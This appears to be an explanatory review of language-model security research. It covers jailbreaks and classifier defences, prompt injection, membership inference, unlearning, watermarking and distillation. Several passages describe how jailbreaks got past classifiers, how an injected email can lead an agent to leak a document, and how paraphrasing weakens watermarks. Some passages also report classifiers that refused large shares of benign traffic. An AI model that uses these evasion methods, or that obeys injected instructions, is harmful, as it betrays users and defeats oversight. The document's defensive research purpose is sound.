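With safety training alone, the Claude 3 and GPT-4-class models resisted all 321 known jailbreaks. The researchers then found a type of improvised device that developers had apparently overlooked. Every commercial model they tested gave dangerous help with it in at least two of ten graded answers, and GPT-4o did so in all ten. Retraining GPT-3.5 to refuse 3,725 recorded attacks stopped the known jailbreaks, but attacks involving this device still succeeded 10% to 60% of the time. This form of adversarial training taught the model to resist attacks similar to those it had seen.

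They also tested classifiers, separate models that read a conversation and block dangerous answers. A classifier can prevent all dangerous answers by blocking everything, so the researchers measured what share of harmless requests each one would refuse if it were strict enough to stop every successful attack. They treated anything above 5% as a failure. The table shows selected results.

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten by a model | Overlooked device | Prompt injection |
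|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 2, full instructions | 0% | 6.5% | 18.3% | 36.5% |
| HarmBench, based on Mistral | 0% | 0.4% | 96.4% | 30.7% |
| HarmBench, based on GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 100% |
| The authors' transcript classifier | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Their own classifier reads both the request and the answer and works through a checklist. A strict program blocks the answer if any item raises a concern or if the checklist is in the wrong format. The format rule protects against text in the conversation meant to take over the classifier.

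The 100% in the first column comes from a single jailbreak out of 321. The classifier has no adjustable threshold, so the only way to stop that one attack was to refuse everything. It let through only 0.3% of the known jailbreaks, although the other classifiers stopped all of them, and it was the only one to stay below the 5% limit against every other kind of attack. But one reliable jailbreak is enough to defeat a public chatbot's defence, because people share them. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the classifier, but their changes either made it less useful or failed to make it more robust overall.

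### Constitutional Classifiers

Several of the same researchers worked on a larger attempt at Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, so an attacker who gets only occasional answers still can't finish. In the paper's rough model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting detailed help with each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting help with all of them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

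The "constitution" lists in ordinary language what the model may and may not discuss. It might permit school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write thousands of example conversations, which developers then translate, paraphrase and alter with known jailbreak methods. They train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. The output classifier re-estimates the danger at every token, so it can stop an answer before it is finished.

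Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a protected model, and about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours in total trying to find one. They had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the protected model also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it impractical to use.

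A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals and required 23.7% more computation. It refused more than 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. However, it covered only chemical weapons, and the bounty hunters never attacked it, so the results of the human test apply to a different system.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, came closer to combining them. They first attacked a version of the older design, set to refuse about 0.1% of a sample of ordinary conversations, and found four universal jailbreaks at the half-detail standard. Some attacks scattered a request through harmless material. Others had the model answer in a disguised form that made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier did not receive. Such tricks can also make the model less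 useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32% and 49%.

To address this, the researchers used an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the question. It took about 50% more compute than the older pair, so they put a lighter classifier in front of it that passes on only about a tenth of the traffic. The table shows the number of serious flaws, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail.

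| Design | Serious flaws | Attack queries | Flaws per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The rate of flaws found per query halves, but the numbers are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four flaws, and two or fewer would occur by chance about one time in five. The two-stage result is stronger evidence, because it turned up five flaws and the old rate would have given between ten and eleven. But the bounty rules and questions had changed by then, and expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with a lot of effort and automated tools.

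The final system replaces the lightweight first stage with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing its answer. This cut computation to a fortieth of the exchange classifier's and refusals to 0.05% of real traffic. In 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The four earlier universal jailbreaks had to reach only half that detail to count, a harder standard for the defender, so the two results are not directly comparable. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues showed that a usable defence can make broad jailbreaks hard to find, though no comparable defence exists against small changes to images.

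### Safeguards on the newest models

Cybersecurity questions are harder to restrict than questions about chemical weapons, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same ones. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, its classifiers passed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts this at under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that some of the queries would be harmless. Anthropic deliberately set a wide safety margin, which it describes as blocking some benign and low-risk requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones.

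Despite that margin, a jailbreak of Fable 5 prompted US export controls, and the model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would perform against new ones, where the retrained models in Wang and colleagues' study were weak.

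People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. In June a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, published screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving information on explosives and other sensitive subjects. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because a jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. Zou and colleagues would probably have counted such answers as successes, while Wang and colleagues would have asked how much practical detail they contained.

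The safeguards' burden on ordinary users has fallen unevenly. An August update reduced the number of biology queries passed to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.1 followed in September with fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo pointed out that, in Anthropic's own results, the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

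Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Access therefore depends partly on who the user is, rather than only on what they ask, and a classifier can't easily judge a user's identity from a conversation.

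OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and also uses classifiers and account monitoring. It reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the remaining 8.5% is high enough that the classifiers and monitoring still matter.

### Prompt injection

The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. For example, an attacker might send the user an email containing hidden instructions to forward a private document to a stranger. When the user asks an AI agent to summarise the day's email, the agent may follow those instructions and leak the document.

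The weakness arises because the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of the email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part begins, and training can teach the model to respect them, but the model still has to infer which sentences are instructions and which are material to read. Wang and colleagues' classifier handles this by surrounding the conversation with random labels, which an attacker can't predict and so can't imitate.

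Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to prevent prompt injection. An injected instruction might tell the model to forward a document, an ordinary task that no list of forbidden subjects would include. Forwarding the document is wrong because the user never asked for it. Even a perfect classifier for chemical weapons could fail to block that instruction.

Agents have improved, though results depend heavily on the test. Attacks succeeded much less often in Anthropic's own tests of coding agents than in the *LivePI* benchmark. Attacks that adapted to the model succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the system card. The tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the rate per attempt and attempts are independent, an attacker who used all 200 would have about a 56% chance of succeeding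 at least once.

Safeguards against misuse can also weaken protection against injection. When Fable 5's classifiers intervened, Opus 4.8 took over, and by these figures it was about five times as easy to hijack. The problem seems to have continued after that release. In Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, as paddo points out, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Even without making either model more robust, a developer can limit the damage by giving an agent access only to what its task requires and having the user confirm anything irreversible. An agent that can read email but not send it can't forward the document, though it may still write a misleading summary.

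## Training data, model ownership and AI as attacker

Prompt injection can make a model leak a document it is reading. Attackers can also target the model itself, to find out what is in its training data or to copy its abilities. The 2024 call listed these topics under privacy and security in two pairs, "membership inference attack vs. machine unlearning" and "watermarking vs. model stealing". The "vs." is slightly misleading for the first pair, because membership inference is also the usual way to check whether unlearning has worked.

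### Testing whether an item was in the training data

Suppose a hospital trains a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who can tell that a person's record was in the training data then knows that person's diagnosis. Authors can test a model in the same way to find out whether its developer trained it on their books.

The simplest test of whether an item was in a model's training data is whether the model's loss on it is low. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this test produces many false positives because some texts are easy for any model to predict. A nursery rhyme, for example, would have a low loss even if that copy of it was not in the training data.

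The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced, corrects for this. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the item and some without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's scores on the item. The attacker then measures the target model's score and calculates

p(score | item in the training data) / p(score | item not in the training data).

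If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the item a member. For example, if the score is the loss, the reference models might average 2.6 on a private letter if they trained on it and 3.0 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. A target model with a loss of 2.5 then gives a ratio of about 20, which is fairly strong evidence that it trained on the letter. For the nursery rhyme, both groups might average 1.0, so a loss of 1.0 gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

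Whether such a test is useful depends mostly on its false positives. If 10 of 1,000 items were in the training data, a test that detects 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members would yield, on average, 0.5 correct hits and 9.9 false ones, so about 95% of the items it flags would be non-members. If 500 of the items were members, the same test would yield 25 correct hits and 5 false ones. Carlini and his co-authors therefore argued for judging attacks by how many members they detect while flagging at most 0.1% of non-members. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and LiRA was ten times as powerful at low false-positive rates.

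### Membership inference on language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute for language models because each reference model has to be trained separately. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters each to test whether earlier attacks had failed only because they were too weak. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack.

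| Model size in Hayes and colleagues | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | One pass over the data | 0.699 |
| 1,018 million | One pass over the data | 0.553 |
| 44 million | One pass over the data | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Two passes over half the data | 0.744 |
| 140 million | Ten passes over the data | 0.797 |

Developers often train large models for a single pass over the data, and in that setting the attack never reached 0.7 when the amount of data suited the model's size. The attack is easier when a model trains on the same data more than once. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) gives a likely reason: LiRA's success is closely related to how much higher a model's loss is on new data than on its training data.

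Of the 1,000 examples with the highest scores in one of the experiments, 713 were members of the training data. Half the examples in the pool were members, so guessing would have found about 500. If only 1% of the pool had been members, about 2.4% of the examples picked by an equally selective test would have been members. Detecting that a text was in the training data is also quite different from recovering it. Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 with meaningful probability, and even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

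Some earlier studies had reported an AUC of about 0.8. Hayes and colleagues explain that those studies took their non-members from text written after the model's training ended, so a test could succeed by telling old text from new. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark based mainly on OLMo 2, whose training data is publicly documented. It avoids this problem by matching members with similar non-members and checking the non-members against the training data. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematical data was the easiest to detect.

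It is also hard to decide what counts as a member of the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with text inside it, while a light paraphrase of a private letter may reveal everything sensitive in the original without matching its wording.

These problems matter in court, where an author who accuses a developer of training on their book needs to show that the test rarely flags models trained without it. This is hard to check because nobody can easily retrain a commercial model without the book. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) concludes that most such evidence is unsound. It makes exceptions for data the author marked in advance and for cases where the model can be made to reproduce the text.

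*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) develops a way for rightholders to test whether a model was trained on their work, by marking the work before publication. Suppose an author generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to put in a book and keeps the rest private. Because the choice was random, a model that wasn't trained on the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a lower loss on it than on all the others. The method can't help with books that are already in circulation.

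### Checking that a model has forgotten

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of certain data from a trained model, for example because someone has asked for their data to be deleted or because an attacker has tampered with the data. Retraining from scratch without the data is the most reliable method, but doing this for every request would take a great deal of computation. Approximate methods change the existing model instead, and researchers compare the result with a retrained model.

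In *Learning to Forget using Hypernetworks*, a paper at the Vancouver workshop, Lara Rangel, Schoepf and colleagues (2024) trained a hypernetwork, a network that generates the parameters of another network. Its training data came from 3.7 million saved versions of a small classifier for handwritten digits, some good at recognising a particular digit and others bad. A user can ask for a high loss on the digits to forget and a low loss on the rest, and the hypernetwork generates a classifier to match. One hypernetwork can handle several such requests, while retraining has to start again for each one.

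When the researchers asked for a classifier that had forgotten the digit 2, the better of their two designs never recognised a 2 and got 90.7% of the other digits right, compared with 91.9% for a classifier retrained without any 2s. The design's membership inference score was 0.37, close to the retrained classifier's 0.33. The retrained classifier's score is the right target because it can't come from memory of a 2.

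This was a proof of concept on an easy problem. The hypernetwork was trained only on versions that recognised the digits 5 to 9 well, so it was never meant to forget those digits. A whole digit is also much easier to separate from the rest of the data than a fact that appears on thousands of web pages.

Membership inference is a poor check on unlearning in large language models. A test with an AUC of 0.55 on the original model is barely better than chance, so it will give nearly the same result whether an unlearning method works or does nothing. For a better check, a developer could plant random strings in the training data, confirm that the test detects them, try to make the model unlearn them, and run the test again.

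Even a model that passes that check may still retain the information, because it can stop producing something while its parameters still make it easy to relearn. Researchers can test for this by briefly training both the model and one that never saw the original data on related material. If the first model recovers the forgotten knowledge much faster than the second learns it, the unlearning was incomplete.

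### Watermarks in generated text

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer puts into a model's output to recognise it later. *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues, 2024) describes a common scheme for text. Before each token, a formula based on the previous token splits the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The model then adds a fixed bias to the score of every green token. If the two halves would otherwise be equally likely, then with a bias of 0.6 the model chooses a green token about 65% of the time. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the formula can count the green tokens.

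Ordinary text would have about 100 green tokens out of 200. If a text has 130, the difference in standard deviations is

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 4.2.

Fewer than one ordinary text in 50,000 would score that high. With 50 tokens and the same 65% share, z would be only 2.1, so short texts are much harder to identify.

Paraphrasing weakens the signal. Suppose someone replaces a random half of the 200 tokens without knowing which are green. Each replacement is green half the time and changes the split for the next token. Only about a quarter of the tokens keep both their original wording and their original split, so the expected green count falls to 107.5 and z to about 1.1. A scheme that uses one fixed split for the whole text is more robust, since the same edits would leave an expected 115 green tokens and a z of 2.1, but an attacker can more easily work out a fixed list from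 a large sample of text.

### How a watermark can hide training data

Another paper at the 2024 workshop, by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, connected the call's two pairs of topics by studying how watermarks affect the generation of copyrighted text and membership inference. To reproduce a passage word for word, a model has to choose particular tokens, and about half of them will be "red", meaning that the watermark discourages the model from choosing them. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a text's tokens lower probabilities. With one watermark, the lowest perplexity among a set of 32-word training passages rose about fivefold on Llama-30B. Over 32 tokens, a fivefold rise makes a passage more than 10^22 times less likely.

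However, the watermark was very strong, with a bias of 10, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 22,000. The paper's appendix also shows that random changes of the same strength to the scores, without a watermark, reduced memorisation by about as much. The protection therefore seems to come from disturbing the model's probabilities, which a developer could do without a watermark.

The same disturbance makes membership inference harder, because the tests rely on those probabilities. A measure that helps prevent a model from reproducing a book could therefore also make it harder for the author to show that the developer trained on it. AUC fell by up to 16.4 percentage points, though the drop was usually smaller. On passages of 256 words, one of the stronger tests lost only 1.3 to 2.5 points across five models. An auditor who knows the green list can also correct for the bias,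 which recovered up to 4.8 points.

The drop in AUC should also be read with caution, because the main test set, WikiMIA, comes from the line of research that Hayes and colleagues criticised for separating members from non-members by date. Some of the drop may therefore reflect a reduced ability to tell old text from new. A regulator could avoid the watermark's effect on these tests by requiring developers to give auditors the model's probabilities before the watermark is applied.

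### Copying a model through its answers

A simple enough model is easy to steal. Suppose the toy cat-and-dog classifier returned its total as well as its answer. An attacker could send an image with one pixel set to 1 and the rest to 0, and the total would be that pixel's weight. After 1,000 queries, the attacker would have the whole model.

A large language model has too many parameters for this, so attackers usually copy its abilities instead. They send it many requests and train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Companies also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Strictly speaking, distillation means matching the original model's probabilities, which commercial services don't fully reveal. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, describes today's version as training on synthetic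 data.

A watermark may expose this kind of copying, but it can't prevent it. A model trained on watermarked answers may become slightly more likely to produce green tokens, an effect known as radioactivity. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) studies this effect when only a small part of the training data is watermarked. If 51% of the copy's tokens were green, the original developer would need about 44,000 of them to reach a z of 4.2. Anyone who can query the copy could collect that many, but they would have to exclude repeated phrases, which aren't independent evidence. The copier could weaken the signal by paraphrasing the answers before training or mixing in more data from elsewhere.

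### The dispute over distillation

Companies have so far described catching distillers by other means. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. Individual requests often looked harmless, but thousands of similar ones arrived from coordinated accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

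In its reply, Interconnects doubted that distillation was crucial to these companies. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, which the newsletter considered negligible for training a language model. It estimated that the other two had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but argued that answers from another model are hard to use well. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, also requires most of the data to come from the model being trained. Many developers outside China also train on other companies' outputs.

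In a joint cybersecurity advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their AI development, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies said Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had warned of countermeasures if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

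The number of copied tokens shows that distillation happened on a large scale, but measuring how much it helped would require training the same model with and without the copied data. Interconnects is right that collecting answers doesn't replace the rest of a company's training. Still, the copying was probably more than a minor shortcut, because Interconnects' estimate of the copied tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax is roughly 8 to 20 times the size of a 20-billion-token dataset used to fine-tune the open model Olmo 3.

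The agencies recommended better detection, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Altering answers has the same weakness as membership inference. If distillers are a small share of customers, even a low false-positive rate could mean that many of the customers who receive worse answers are innocent, and they might never find out.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. These methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Reasoning is especially valuable to someone copying a model because it shows how the model reached an answer. But Anthropic can only count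 the extraction it knows about, and Martindale noted that companies can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which is harder to stop.

### Language models as attackers

The call's other main heading was the use of models as tools for attack and defence. In a position paper at the workshop, *Advancing NLP Security by Leveraging LLMs as Adversarial Engines*, Srinivasan, Mahbub and Sadovnik (2024) proposed using language models to generate attacks on text classifiers. Earlier work had used language models to replace individual words. The authors expected that the models could also write a single phrase that fools a classifier on many inputs, and produce attacks that read more naturally than existing ones. Developers could then use these attacks to find weaknesses and train more robust models.

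Soon afterwards, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested a more demanding use. AI agents were given the code of 75 defences against adversarial images and asked to break each one. Of these defences, 51 were published research code and 24 were simplified versions written as exercises for students. An attack succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

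Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke the most real defences, 21%, and 54% of the exercises. The next table shows how many real defences it got through at each stage.

| Stage of the attack | Defences out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier in a usable form | 31 |
| Calculate gradients through it | 22 |
| Make a successful attack with one gradient step | 13 |
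| Make a successful attack with many steps (PGD) | 11 |

In half the failures, the agent never got a working version of the classifier to attack. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. The low score was therefore due as much to untidy software as to the strength of the defences.

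Agents have improved a great deal since then. *Claudini* (2026) used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to invent new algorithms for jailbreaks and prompt injection. An agent proposed a method, wrote the code, received a score and tried again, building on earlier methods without human help. The resulting algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing ones, including on test cases the agents had not seen. On one task they also beat automatically tuned versions of the older algorithms.

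The two results aren't directly comparable, because the *Claudini* agents attacked language models and had a ready-made system for testing their ideas. Their algorithms also need access to the target model's internals, so they don't automatically work on a private model. Still, Srinivasan and colleagues had forecast only that language models would write adversarial text, and these agents did the work of attack researchers by writing better programs for finding it.

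Automated attack research could make evaluations of defences more reliable. Developers often test a new defence only against existing attacks, without adapting them to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks, some by people and some by language models, to break 12 well-known defences fully or substantially. *Claudini* proposes automated attack research as the minimum test for any new defence. This would cost far less than hiring experts each time, though a defence that passed could still fail against a better agent.

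In ordinary computer security, the same skills can help a defender find a flaw before release or an attacker exploit it afterwards. Carlini and colleagues noted that attackers already have tools for many common flaws, so a language model helps them most where no such tool exists. Access restrictions on the strongest models are meant to favour defenders, but distillation can undermine those restrictions. Anthropic accused Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, of distilling the cybersecurity abilities of leading US models, and warned that companies have released distilled models without matching safeguards.
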